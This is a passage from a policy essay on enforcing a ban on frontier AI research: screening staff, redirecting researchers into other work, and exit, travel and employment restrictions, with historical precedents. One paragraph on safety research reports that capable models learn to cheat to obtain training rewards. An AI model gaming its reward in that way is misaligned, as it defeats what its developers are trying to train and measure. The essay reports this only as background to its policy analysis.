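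Attestations are a cheaper way to check compliance. Scher would have organisations regularly submit statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no restricted research is under way or planned. American law already requires chief executives to certify their companies' accounts personally, and they can face criminal penalties for false statements. Signing makes it hard for employees to claim later that they didn't know the rules, and may lead a nervous employee to ask questions first. But a company that confines a project to a small group can collect five honest statements from employees who don't know about it. Scher accepts that attestations would not stop a highly competent adversary.

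Polygraphs record signs of arousal, such as pulse and breathing, while someone answers questions. Honest people also show these signs when an official accuses them of a crime. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraphs for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher thinks even a weak signal could prompt a closer look. This may be reasonable when investigators already have a suspect, but it is less so when they test everyone on a long list.

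### Why screening everyone produces false alarms

Suppose a government checks 70,000 people, about as many as attend the top AI conferences, and 70 of them are breaking the ban. If the check catches 80% of violators and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, it would catch 56 violators, miss 14, and flag about 3,500 innocent people. Only about one in 63 people flagged would be guilty.

These numbers are invented, but the result would be similar for any rare offence. If each case took one investigator two weeks, the 3,553 flags would take about 150 investigators a full year. Half of the flags would be correct only if the check wrongly flagged no more than 0.08% of innocent people, about a sixtieth of the rate assumed here.

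The same check performs very differently in other circumstances:

| People checked | Violators among them | Violators caught | Innocent people flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 | 70 | 56 | 3,497 | 1.6% |
| 70,000 | 700 | 560 | 3,465 | 14% |
| 5,000 | 35 | 28 | 248 | 10% |
| 70,000, with a second check on everyone flagged | 70 | 45 | 175 | 20% |

In the first two rows, the check looks better when more people are breaking the law, so a ban that deters nearly everyone makes mass screening less useful. The third row assumes that half of the violators belong to a group of 5,000 whom officials have good reason to watch. Checking only that group avoids more than 3,200 false alarms but leaves the other 35 violators unchecked.

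A second check helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. A polygraph after an interview would probably flag many of the same anxious people. Records of employment, income or rented chips would be more independent. Blix similarly found intelligence especially useful when it came from more than one source.

Officials should therefore start from a specific reason for suspicion, such as a tip, an unexplained cluster of chips, or several former teammates who stop answering letters in the same month, rather than use interviews or polygraphs to search the whole register for suspects. Investigators can then use the register to find people to question. Even then, no one should lose a job or a passport over the result of a single check.

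### Privacy, repression and foreign recruiters

Officials would know where people on the register worked and what they were good at, and could call them in for questions, even though they had broken no law. A government can reduce this burden by keeping the register small and the entries brief, and by logging every search so that an outside body can punish misuse. Scher suggests that automated checks of code and AI use could protect privacy by passing only suspicious cases to a human. Even with these measures, people on the register would live under supervision that few other law-abiding professionals accept.

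Political repression is a more serious danger. Scher warns that someone could misuse the mechanisms in the catalogue to suppress opponents or legitimate research. An authoritarian government could accuse a scientist who criticizes it of doing restricted research, search the scientist's home and claim to be enforcing a treaty. Scher proposes that search warrants might need approval from an international judge accepted by the host country. Independent appeals and a ban on recording political views would help in countries where courts can overrule the police, but would help little elsewhere. An international body should be wary of demanding long lists of names from governments that already imprison their critics.

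The last objection is that a register would give foreign recruiters a list of people to approach. Governments cannot promise that nobody will steal it. Ji (2026), in *Seoul races to contain data leak exposing Lee, his aides and bodyguards*, described a leak of personal information about South Korea's president and his bodyguards, which one would expect a government to protect closely.

Recruiters can already find thousands of names on published papers, so a bare list would add little. The register would become dangerous once officials added who has unpublished skills, who has lost a job, and which few hundred people matter most. A government could store those details in separate systems, with code numbers in place of names, and keep the list of the most important people offline. It could also leave out home addresses and contact people through their employers or lawyers where possible. These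 measures would make the register slower to use, which is acceptable if officials consult it only when they have a reason to.

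## Finding researchers other work

With a register, a government would know where its most important AI researchers are and what they can do, but it would still need to give them a reason to stay away from restricted research. The science centres could assume that a former Soviet weapons designer wanted wages. AI researchers work for more varied reasons, and an offer that suits one may not interest another.

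### What researchers would lose

Some Soviet weapons scientists who reached the United States were willing to take entry-level jobs to gain experience and contacts, according to Eisner's *U.S. Could Benefit Greatly From Aiding Ex-Soviet Scientists*. But leading AI researchers are used to choosing between employers, and many could live on their savings for years. *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic* (Southern, 2026) reports that two senior researchers left Google for those companies in one week of June 2026: Noam Shazeer, who helped lead work on the Gemini models, and John Jumper, known for AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes the best researchers as so scarce that they can push their companies to change policy.

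A ban would weaken AI researchers' position in the job market, because the employers competing for them are mostly frontier AI companies, which would all have to stop the same work at once. Researchers who hold shares in those companies could also lose much of their wealth. A junior engineer who joined a few months before the ban would have less to fall back on than readers of headlines about pay might expect.

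Work that satisfies a researcher's curiosity is harder to replace than income. Jacob Coxon, who worked on making models more capable, joined OpenAI in 2023, moved to Anthropic in May 2026 and resigned four months later. He recalled that the job had at first felt much like any other mathematical research, according to *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (不懂经, 2026), a Chinese newsletter's account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight former laboratory staff. A person who enjoys AI research as mathematics might be content with another difficult problem, but probably not with a well-paid job maintaining a shopping website.

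Status matters too. The researchers Curi describes argue publicly with their own executives and get results. After a ban, few people would care what they thought about training methods. Unlike a monthly cheque, a professorship or a post at a well-known institute would restore some of that standing. Such posts might have to compete with foreign recruiters, who could offer a laboratory, a team and thousands of chips.

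A programme can do least about researchers who are motivated by belief. A researcher who thinks that advanced AI would cure diseases may regard every year of a ban as a year of avoidable deaths, and a nationalist may think it a duty to help one country win. Neither will give up the work for a grant. But some people work on advanced AI only because they expect others to go ahead anyway. Scher and colleagues note that Elon Musk has explained his own participation this way. Convincing evidence that rivals have stopped would probably influence such people more than an offer of other work.

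### What they think of a halt

Many researchers might welcome a halt. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted to stop training new models altogether. The accounts are anonymous, and worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter, so we cannot infer from them what share of the staff holds each view.

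In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI and the chief executive of Anthropic, signed the public statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the means to "deliberately pace" automated AI research, but they did not ask for a ban. One signatory, Leo Gao of OpenAI, wrote that going slower would help but that nobody was willing to stop alone. Most of the signatories presumably kept building AI after they signed, as one would expect if they were unwilling to stop alone.

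Concern may also be greatest among senior staff, the people a programme would most need to reach. Fortune (2026) quoted a researcher who said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". When Coxon resigned, he wrote that executives and senior researchers privately express fears that they tone down for the press. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed with him (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). These are the impressions of people who are themselves worried, but they knew their senior colleagues well.

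Opinion in the wider field seems to have moved towards slowing AI development. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, described by The Decoder, about 35% wanted slower development, about 35% wanted faster development and 27% liked the current pace. Those who wanted it much faster outnumbered those who wanted it much slower by three to one. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys may have drawn on different groups and used different questions, so the size of the change is uncertain.

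Most of this unease comes from concerns other than extinction. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) found that researchers' worries were more ordinary than the public debate implies. Asked what worried them most about AI, 3% of more than 4,000 respondents named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026). That figure excludes anyone who ranked extinction second. Still, if a government justified its ban entirely by the danger of extinction, many researchers outside the leading companies might not share its reasons.

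This evidence suggests that many researchers would stop willingly, and some would be relieved, but it is little help in predicting what the rest would do. Even if 60% of the 5,000 technical staff at top companies supported a halt, 2,000 would be opposed or undecided. Those who signed petitions are the most likely to apply for a grant in safety research, so a programme that waited for applications could fill up with people who would never have broken the law. Officials would need to approach the others themselves.

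### Grants, retraining, jobs and paid leave

A grant for permitted research suits people who want to choose their own problems. In the Russian survey, 61% of respondents thought that Western grants and contracts had encouraged the country's scientists to do more non-military work, according to the Wilson Center. This was only their opinion of the profession, and a record of the scientists' later work would be better evidence. An AI grant should forbid its holder to do restricted research for anybody else. Congress imposed a narrower condition on the IPP, according to GAO, barring it from using money available after the 1999 financial year to pay people who still worked on chemical or biological weapons, or on missiles to deliver them.

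Retraining takes a person further from restricted work because it leads to a different profession. However, it's slow, and a well-known researcher would have to start again among junior colleagues. Eisner's émigrés accepted that because they had few alternatives. Retraining would suit people early in their careers, or engineers whose tasks AI systems have taken over, better than the few hundred people who could lead development of a frontier model.

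Private companies could employ many of the others without public money. The IPP approved a project only after an American company agreed to take part, and an industry consortium checked that each proposal had at least the outline of a business plan. The programme still struggled to show that it had created lasting jobs, partly because its scientists were trying to create products in countries with weak economies. AI researchers would enter an existing job market, so a government might need to do little more than explain to employers which skills they may lawfully use, and perhaps pay part of a new recruit's first-year salary. It should be more careful with companies that own many chips, since they might want a former frontier researcher for the knowledge the ban covers.

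Officials have the most control over researchers' work when the state employs them directly. Enforcing the ban would also create jobs for researchers. Scher and colleagues want AI chips with tamper-resistant mechanisms that show what the chips are doing, and someone has to design these mechanisms and try to defeat them. The domestic agency would need specialists who can recognise a prohibited training method. But a government that hires its best AI researchers has also gathered the staff for a secret project. Chinese officials would have good reason to distrust an American institute full of former OpenAI staff, whatever its stated purpose. The government could reduce that suspicion by spreading the researchers over several agencies and letting foreign auditors visit.

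The last option is to pay people not to work. Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, already does this. TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent 'In Despair' Reportedly About Google DeepMind's Noncompete Rules* (2025) describes contracts that stop some departing employees from joining competitors while the company continues to pay them. Six months is common, and some senior researchers must wait a year. Google defended the terms as standard, while critics said they could drive researchers abroad. This paid leave is the closest existing practice to redirecting AI researchers, and it at least shows that an employer can pay some of them to stay out of the field.

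A year of paid leave would be less effective under a ban. The practice is worth its cost to Google because AI moves so fast that what a departing researcher knows is much less useful to a rival twelve months later. One former DeepMind employee complained to the press that no company wants to hire someone who can start only in a year, because a year is "forever in AI" (Business Today, 2025). If a ban succeeded, the field would slow down, and the same knowledge would stay valuable for much longer. A government could not rely on one year of leave to make a researcher harmless, and might have to keep paying for as long as the ban lasted.

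Long paid leave also satisfies none of the researchers' motives except money, an objection that Avrorin, the scientific director at the Urals laboratory, made in 1992. Paid leave is more useful as a temporary measure. In the first six months after a ban, many researchers would be deciding what to do next, and recruiters would know it. A government could start paying salaries immediately, without reviewing proposals, and give everyone time to find something better.

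Some researchers would need that time. The newsletter 不懂经 quotes a former laboratory employee who planned to stop taking part, resign, and then tell people roughly why, but had no idea what to do after that. Another researcher left Anthropic in February 2026 partly to write poetry, according to Axios' *AI+* (2026). A government enforcing a ban should be happy with that choice, and it has no reason to insist that every former researcher remain a scientist.

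### How close the new work is to the old

The easiest move for AI researchers is into narrow applied AI. Somebody who trained language models could soon be training models to read medical scans, and the draft agreement encourages such work. But useful methods spread to other applications. The transformer's inventors tested it mainly on translation, which would have looked like a narrow task to any official in 2017. Researchers can move from narrow to frontier work just as easily, as Jumper did when he went from protein structures to a frontier company.

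A funder could reduce this risk by paying for new uses of established methods. A hospital that wants to detect tumours usually needs better data, careful testing and staff who understand the results, and rarely needs a new way to train neural networks. Reviewers could therefore approve most applied projects quickly and look closely at those that promise to make training cheaper or ask for many more chips than similar projects use. Some researchers would find applied work dull because they prefer inventing methods.

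Other sciences are further from AI research and may satisfy researchers' curiosity better. Mathematics, physics and biology have plenty of hard problems, and many AI researchers studied one of these subjects first. Existing AI models could make the change easier. Mills mentions that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, and a former AI researcher who knew how to work with such a model would be a valuable colleague in many departments. If a government allowed scientists to use a model that powerful, it should have them send questions through a monitored service, so that they never handle the model's weights. It should also keep former AI researchers out of fields with their own dangers, such as work on dangerous viruses, where a machine-learning expert could create a second problem.

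Universities would have room for some of the displaced researchers. Frazier (2026) argues in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that AI companies have been drawing professors and students away, to the point where society may lack the expertise to govern what the companies build. A ban could bring researchers back to universities, where they could teach statistics, computing and the risks of AI. However, the draft agreement would forbid them to teach prohibited methods, which might be the subject they know best.

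Ordinary software work is likely to absorb the most people, and most of it has little to do with restricted research. Someone who writes accounting software for a bank learns nothing new about training frontier models. The main exception is work on very large computing systems. An engineer who keeps tens of thousands of chips running for a cloud company practises one of the skills a secret project would need most. Software may also offer fewer jobs than it used to, since AI now writes so much code.

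Many researchers would choose safety research first, but it is also the work closest to restricted research. The case for supporting it is unusually strong, because Scher and colleagues want the halt to last until someone has worked out how to build superintelligence safely. If nobody works on that problem, the ban has no natural end. But safety work often produces better training methods. Researchers concerned about safety helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgements of a model's answers guide its training. This method made models better behaved and much more useful as products.

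The same difficulty would arise under a ban. Mills explains that companies improve their models through trial and error with rewards, and that capable models learn to cheat to get the reward. A researcher who stopped the cheating would make the models safer but would also make this kind of training more effective, so a reviewer could not approve the safety improvement without also allowing the more effective training.

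Some safety work is less awkward because it usually requires no new training method. Examples are testing existing models, finding out how they reach their answers, and checking whether companies have kept their promises. Several of the former staff 不懂经 describes have gone into independent auditing or public advocacy. A government could fund this kind of safety work freely and treat research on safer training as controlled research. The controlled research would need a few very good people, and it would probably appeal to the senior researchers who are most worried about AI.

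### Moving people one at a time

Suppose a company closes its frontier laboratory and a government offers to fund all 200 of the staff as an institute for medical AI. This would be quick and popular. The researchers would keep their colleagues, and inspectors would have only one site to visit. But the institute would also keep most of the laboratory's expertise. In a large training project, one person knows how to clean the data, another can tell from a graph that a run is about to fail, and a third remembers why the team abandoned a promising idea two years ago. Each could do little alone, but as a group they could return to frontier work within weeks if someone gave them the chips.

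A ban is meant to end teams' collective ability to do the banned work, so a government should normally support individuals and spread them among employers. It could let people move in twos and threes, since few would accept an offer that cut them off from everyone they liked working with. It should be strictest about separating the groups that ran the largest training projects. A country might want its teams back if another country broke the agreement, but if every government kept a team in reserve for that reason, the ban would be much easier to break.

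Germany after the Second World War illustrates both approaches. In April 1946 the occupying powers issued Control Council Law No. 25, which banned military research and applied work in fields such as nuclear physics and rocket propulsion. It required permission for some other kinds of applied research, and laboratories had to report on their work. The draft agreement divides AI research in a similar way. Law No. 25 didn't offer other work to the researchers whose work it banned, and the powers that enforced it were competing to hire them.

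The United States brought over about 1,600 German specialists through Operation Paperclip. In October 1946 the Soviet Union took more than 2,000, most of whom had no real choice. Wernher von Braun's rocket engineers had built the V-2 missile for Germany. The Americans kept them together, first in Texas and from 1950 in Alabama. The group developed the Redstone missile, which could carry a nuclear warhead, and later led work on the Saturn V, the rocket that took astronauts to the moon.

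Paperclip was a success for the American government, which wanted to use the engineers' skills and deny them to the Soviet Union. It is a poor model for an AI ban because it preserved a dangerous capability and gave it to a new owner. It also shows that a good team can survive defeat, a move across an ocean and several years of uncertainty, so an AI team could surely survive a mere change of name and funder.

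Other German engineers found foreign employers by themselves. The aircraft designer Kurt Tank took colleagues to Argentina, where they built a jet fighter, and he later designed another in India. In the early 1960s German rocket engineers worked on missiles for Egypt. Most went home within a few years, after Israeli agents threatened or attacked some of them and others were offered work in West Germany. Nobody can separate the effect of the job offers from that of the threats, but the episode suggests that an offer can still help bring back an expert who has left. A government should therefore keep its programme open to people who took a job abroad and regret it.

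### South Africa, Iraq and Libya

South Africa built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them around 1990. It had no equivalent of the ISTC, and its experts mostly had to find other work within a shrinking arms industry or outside it. Some of the country's skills later reached Libya. Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges, two engineers whose firm had supplied South Africa's own uranium enrichment programme, helped produce equipment for Libya's, and both eventually pleaded guilty in a South African court. Because they had been contractors, a redirection programme for the staff of the weapons laboratories would probably have missed them. A programme based on AI companies' payrolls would similarly miss people at the outside firms that build and run the companies' clusters.

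South Africa made an individual arrangement for Wouter Basson, an army doctor who had run its secret chemical and biological weapons programme. His trips to Libya in the 1990s alarmed the American and British governments. In 1995 Nelson Mandela's government took him back into the military medical service, partly to keep him under supervision. Employing him directly was cheap and quick, but it put on the public payroll a man whom prosecutors later charged with crimes including murder, although a court acquitted him. Under an AI ban, officials may face the same unpleasant choice with someone who seems ready to work abroad. If they make generous offers only to people who look disloyal, they will give others a reason to appear so.

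Help came late for Iraq's weapons scientists. The American-led invasion removed the government in April 2003, but the State Department didn't announce a programme to employ them until that December, and the Energy Department extended the IPP to Iraq only in 2004. In the meantime, the state was collapsing and an insurgency was growing. Abu Malik, a chemical weapons engineer, had worked at Saddam Hussein's Muthanna plant. According to the American military, he joined al-Qaeda in Iraq in 2005, later helped Islamic State, and died in an air strike in January 2015. He may have joined out of conviction, so a civilian job might not have changed his mind, but he would have been easier to reach before the insurgents recruited him.

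Libya was a simpler case because its government had agreed in December 2003 to give up its weapons programmes and could tell foreign officials which people had worked on them. Its nuclear research centre at Tajoura turned to renewable energy and desalination. The IPP began helping Libyan scientists in 2004, though GAO saw the expansion to Iraq and Libya partly as the Energy Department's attempt to keep the programme relevant. No evaluation has established how many Iraqi or Libyan experts would have sold their skills without this support, so these cases are more useful as warnings about timing and coverage than as evidence that redirection works.

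### If the Russian survey's rates applied to AI

In the Russian survey, 25% of scientists without a Western grant would consider working in a hostile state, compared with 12% of those with one. If the same rates applied to forbidden AI research among the 5,000 technical staff at the top companies, 1,250 would consider it if none received support, and 600 if all did.

There are good reasons to doubt both numbers. The Russian scientists answered a question about living in a particular country, not about breaking a law at home. Many of them were poor, and if the grants worked mainly by relieving poverty, similar grants would have much less effect on people with savings. If the grants worked by providing interesting projects and foreign colleagues, the effect might carry over better. Some of the gap between the two groups probably existed before anyone received a grant. Many AI researchers already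 want a slowdown, which suggests far fewer than a quarter would consider forbidden work.

The calculation also assumes that everyone accepts the offer. If only half did, and they were no different from those who declined, 300 of the supported researchers and 625 of the unsupported ones would still be willing to break the ban, a total of 925. The people who declined might be the most willing to break it, in which case the total would be higher.

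The table keeps the proportional effect of the Russian grants but starts from lower rates of willingness.

| Willing without support | Number among 5,000 | Number if all are supported | People dissuaded | People supported for each one dissuaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1,250 | 600 | 650 | 8 |
| 5% | 250 | 120 | 130 | 38 |
| 1% | 50 | 24 | 26 | 192 |

The 600 would be people who might listen to an offer from a secret project, and most would never receive one or would back out when they thought about prison. But a project that wanted 50 people would still have 12 candidates for every place, compared with 25 without the programme. Halving the number of willing researchers would therefore not leave a determined government short of staff.

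But it would make recruitment riskier. Suppose a recruiter wants five people and cannot tell in advance who is willing. If 25% of researchers were willing, the recruiter would have to approach about 20, and about 15 would refuse. At 12%, it would take about 42 approaches, with 37 refusals. If each person who refused had a 5% chance of reporting the approach, the chance of at least one report would rise from 54% to 85%. A recruiter who knew the candidates personally would do better, which is another reason to separate former teams.

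How much of the programme is worthwhile depends on which row of the table is closest to the truth. At 25%, supporting eight people to dissuade one could be good value, given what a single expert might contribute to a banned project. At 1%, a government would support 192 people for each one it dissuaded, and nearly all of them would have obeyed the law anyway. The government could estimate the percentage by surveying researchers anonymously before the ban began. If few were willing to break the ban, it could let most of the 5,000 find their own jobs, with paid leave for those who needed time, and concentrate on individual offers to the top tier.

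## Restricting where researchers go and whom they work for

Some researchers would turn down every offer of permitted work, and a government would have to decide what to do if they wanted to leave the country. It has four legal tools. An exit ban forbids a person to leave. A permission rule allows travel only after an official approves it. An employment ban lets people travel freely but forbids them to work for certain foreign employers. An offer of residence restricts nobody and is meant to draw experts from a risky country to a safer one.

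Governments have used all four on scientists and engineers, most of whom had broken no law. Most AI researchers would also have broken no law on the day a ban began.

### Exit bans

Soviet citizens needed an exit visa to go abroad, and the authorities often refused one to people who had done secret work, sometimes many years after they had left it. Russia kept a milder version. Under its 1996 law on leaving and entering the country, people with access to top-secret information accept a limit on foreign travel in their employment contracts. The limit can last five years from the day they last saw such information, and a government commission can extend it to ten. Officials enforce it mainly by withholding the person's passport. These people have committed no offence, but unlike the staff of private AI companies, they agreed to the limit when they took the job.

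The best-known attempt to stop weapons experts at an airport took place in 1992. According to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Chronology of North Korea's Missile Trade and Developments*, a Russian named Anatoliy Rubtsov began recruiting missile specialists that February in Miass, a town in the Urals. He offered $1,500 to $4,000 a month for work abroad, including in North Korea. Even a few years later, a mid-level Russian researcher earned only about $100 a month. A Russian security official recalled in The Independent's *Russia blocks scientists' departure* that Rubtsov was working for North Korea but claimed to have Moscow's authority. Some of the engineers may therefore have thought the trip was legal.

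Ten of them flew out in August to check that the offer was genuine. On 15 October police stopped 32 engineers at Moscow's Sheremetyevo airport, and a second group in November brought the total to 64. The authorities kept the October group at a rest house near Moscow for two months and then sent them home. Russia also expelled two North Korean diplomats and threatened to suspend diplomatic relations. In January 1993 North Korea promised not to employ Russian missile and nuclear experts.

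The police had an easier task because dozens of colleagues from the same design bureau were trying to fly to Pyongyang together. Even so, nobody can be sure that the police stopped the transfer of knowledge. The Los Angeles Times' *N. Korean Missiles Have Russian Roots, Explosive Theory Suggests* reports that some experts thought Russian help ended in the early 1990s, while others thought it continued. A later Washington Post report, which IOL republished, describes partly circumstantial evidence that the bureau's designs reached North Korea anyway. Parrish and Robinson mention Chinese reports that Ukrainian missile experts, whom border guards in Moscow could not have stopped, were on site to help with a North Korean launch in August 1998.

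China has recently given its exit bans a firmer legal basis. A State Council regulation, which Mok (2026), in *State Council, Regulations for the Control of Entry and Exit*, dates to 22 July, took effect on 15 September 2026. Sinocism's translation of the *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026) shows three grounds for a ban:

- an administrative detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally;
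- unlawful acts abroad that endanger national security;
- a breach of rules such as export controls that may endanger industrial or technological security.

A ban imposed on either of the first two grounds lasts from six months to three years. The regulation sets no time limit for the third ground, which is the one most likely to affect an AI engineer. Officials must give the person written reasons and explain how to appeal, unless doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so an engineer they suspect of leaking technology might never learn the reasons for his ban.

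China's internet regulator said the rules were aimed at people involved in illegal cross-border activity and that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026). The Japanese export-control centre CISTEC reads the regulation more broadly in *《出入国管理に関する国務院の規定》* (2026), as a clear legal basis for stopping people who might threaten national security, even if they have not broken a specific rule. The translated text supports the narrower reading on the technology ground, because that ground requires a breach.

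Officials used exit bans before the regulation existed. In early 2026 they reportedly barred two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving China while they investigated its $2 billion sale to Meta. The bans kept the founders within reach of investigators, and the government later ordered Meta to undo the purchase. But Manus had moved from China to Singapore before the authorities acted, and its staff had presumably taken much of their knowledge with them.

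A democracy could also stop people from leaving, though it might lack the means to enforce an exit ban. In *Haig v. Agee* (1981), the US Supreme Court let the State Department revoke the passport of a former CIA officer who was exposing the agency's staff abroad. But the United States does not routinely inspect passports at departure. It relies on passenger lists from airlines, which would not include someone who drove to Canada. Enforcing an exit ban would require either new border checks or help from neighbouring countries.

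### Permission to travel

China controls its AI researchers mainly by requiring them to ask permission before traveling abroad. In 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities were warning leading AI entrepreneurs to avoid the United States. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* attributes the restrictions to fears that researchers would leak technical information, that American companies would buy valuable technology, and that the United States would detain executives as bargaining chips.

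By May 2026 the advice had become an obligation for some people. According to a Bloomberg report that ThePrint published as *China tightens overseas travel curbs on AI talent at firms like Alibaba* (2026), certain founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, now needed official approval before going abroad. China had long imposed such limits on nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state companies. Some private-sector engineers had previously been required to report their travel plans, but they did not need approval. Officials were now selecting private employees for their importance to the country, and not only by their rank or employer.

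In September the controls began to cover some families. 黃 (2026), in *怕都跑去美國？*, summarises another Bloomberg report that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives need approval even for short trips. The measure isn't a total ban, and it is unclear whether it applies to every restricted person's family. The relatives have broken no law and may know nothing about AI. The stated concern is technology leaks, but a rule like this also gives a researcher travelling abroad a strong reason to come back.

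It is too early to know whether these controls have kept knowledge in China. ThePrint's report warns that ambitious engineers may go abroad earlier in their careers, before officials consider them important enough to restrict, and that Chinese companies may find it harder to recruit. A government planning an AI ban would face the same problem, with departures concentrated in the months before its restrictions began. If it announced in March that leading researchers would need permission to travel from September, those most determined to continue their work would have six months to leave.

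Taiwan applies a narrower rule. Since 2022, its law on relations with mainland China has required people who work on "national core key technologies" with a certain level of government funding to get approval before travelling to the mainland. The requirement continues for three years after they leave the work, and violators face fines of NT$2 million (at least $60,000) to NT$10 million. The engineers covered are mostly civilians, and they don't need approval to travel to other countries.

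The Taiwanese rule is easier to justify than the Chinese one because it covers only one destination, which the government regards as a threat. It is also easy to avoid, since a traveller can fly to Tokyo and buy a ticket to China there. Recruiters can also approach engineers at home. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators said they were looking into 11 Chinese companies suspected of poaching engineers inside Taiwan, some through front companies. South Korea's planned database of key engineers has the same weakness.

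### Bans on working for foreign employers

American law focuses more on what people do and for whom than on where they are. For example, under the "deemed export" rule, the law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign employee in California as an export to the employee's country. A company must first get a licence from the Commerce Department if it would need one to send the same technology there. The rule exempts permanent residents, refugees and published research.

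The company does most of the enforcement, because it decides who may open which files. When it applies for certain work visas, it must also state whether the new employee will need such a licence. The employee has broken no law and may lose access to only one project. The rule exempts published work, which limits its use in AI because researchers have published so many of their methods. Under an AI ban, the rule would be useful mainly for research that is controlled but still legal, since nobody could lawfully share prohibited research with colleagues of any nationality.

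A rule issued in October 2022 went much further, requiring "US persons" to get a licence before supporting the development or production of advanced chips at factories in China, even if no American technology was involved. US persons include citizens and permanent residents wherever they live. An American engineer in Shanghai who lawfully serviced a machine on 6 October could therefore need a licence to do the same job a week later.

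Companies reacted within days. ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China, and American suppliers withdrew engineers from the Chinese memory-chip maker YMTC. The Wall Street Journal counted at least 43 American citizens among the senior executives of 16 Chinese chip companies. These executives had to leave their jobs or risk legal trouble, though some could change their citizenship instead. AMEC, a Chinese maker of chip-manufacturing equipment, had listed its founder, Gerald Yin, as American in its company filings, but by 2025 it listed him as Chinese.

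The rule clearly got people to stop work, because employers feared penalties and enforced it. Its effect on Chinese chip-making is much harder to measure, because the United States restricted equipment at the same time. China's largest chipmaker, SMIC, still produced an advanced processor for a Huawei phone in 2023. Local engineers had presumably taken over some of the work, and a foreign AI project could also rely on local staff if it had enough of them.

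This is the most useful American precedent for an AI ban. A law could forbid covered researchers to do AI work, in person or remotely, for any employer on a published list, while leaving them free to visit those employers' countries as tourists. Prosecutors could then track payments and contracts instead of travel. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to apply their criminal law to their nationals abroad, so an AI agreement that did the same would have a precedent.

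### Offers of residence

In October 1992, the month of the arrests at Sheremetyevo, the US Congress tried to attract the same kind of people. The original Soviet Scientists Immigration Act offered up to 750 visas over four years, not counting spouses and children, to scientists and engineers from the former Soviet Union with expertise in nuclear, chemical, biological or other high-technology fields (*Public Law 102-509*, 1992). Congress raised the limit to 950 in 2002 and opened a second four-year period (*Soviet Scientists Immigration Act of 1992*, as amended).

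The law let these scientists apply for the relevant visa without the sponsorship of an American employer, which applicants normally needed. It also let the attorney general classify them as people of exceptional ability even if they had no advanced degree. An immigration official made the decision, and no country had to guard its border, but the scientists still needed their own government's permission to leave.

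Even the higher limit of 950 visas could have covered only about 1% to 3% of the estimated number of senior weapons scientists. Congress's decision to raise the limit suggests that some scientists wanted the visas, but those who moved to the United States might otherwise have gone to Germany or stayed in Russia. The law therefore provides no direct evidence that fewer scientists went to hostile states.

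Residence offers may be more useful with AI researchers, because they already move between countries for work and a few hundred visas could cover much of the top tier. The receiving government would have to strictly limit the work they did after arriving, to avoid repeating Operation Paperclip, in which the United States recruited German scientists and put many of them to work on weapons. If the United States and China both joined the ban, an American offer to Chinese researchers would look like poaching under cover of the agreement, so such offers should go only to people from countries outside it.

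### The right to leave

Article 12 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty of 1966, provides that "everyone shall be free to leave any country, including his own". A government may restrict this right only by law and only when necessary to protect national security, public order, public health or morals, or other people's rights. The United States ratified the treaty in 1992. China signed it in 1998 but has not ratified it.

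The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, explained the exception in its General Comment No. 27 of 1999. A restriction must be capable of achieving its purpose, be the least intrusive way of doing so, and be proportionate to the interest it protects. In an example close to the AI case, the committee said that a state may not prevent people from leaving merely because they hold state secrets.

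The European Court of Human Rights applied a similar test to Russia's secrecy rules under a European treaty. In *Bartik v. Russia* (2006) and *Soltysyak v. Russia* (2011), it ruled for a former rocket-company employee and a retired officer whom Russia had kept from travelling abroad for years after they left their jobs. In the second case, the court pointed out that the officer could have passed on what he knew without leaving the country or even meeting anyone, so keeping him in Russia did little to protect the secrets.

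Supporters of an AI ban could reply that the danger is far greater, and that if superintelligence might kill everyone, no inconvenience to a few thousand travellers seems disproportionate. That argument addresses only the part of the test that weighs the restriction against the danger. However large the danger, a travel restriction must also be likely to reduce it, and there must be no milder measure that would work as well.

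If 1% of the 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies, or 50 people, would work for a secret foreign project, a permission rule for the whole group would restrict 100 people for every one it was meant to stop. If each person took two foreign trips a year and an official spent two hours on each application, about a dozen officials could do the work. They could consider cases individually, give reasons, and answer quickly.

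An exit ban on all 5,000 would still fail the test, because a ban on working for listed employers is less intrusive and also covers people who work remotely. The employment ban would probably pass, since it barely restricts the right to leave, and it is mild enough to apply to all 5,000, not only the top tier. Requiring permission to travel could be justified for some of the few hundred people in the top tier, if the requirement covered only countries outside the ban and officials had to show why that person's trip was dangerous. The requirement should expire after a year or two, and a trip should be lawful if officials have not answered the request within, say, ten days.

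Now suppose a government extended the permission rule to 500,000 people, including students, ordinary software engineers and chip company staff. The extra 495,000 know much less, so suppose only one in 10,000 of them could be useful to a secret project and would agree to join it. That adds about 50 people to the original 50.

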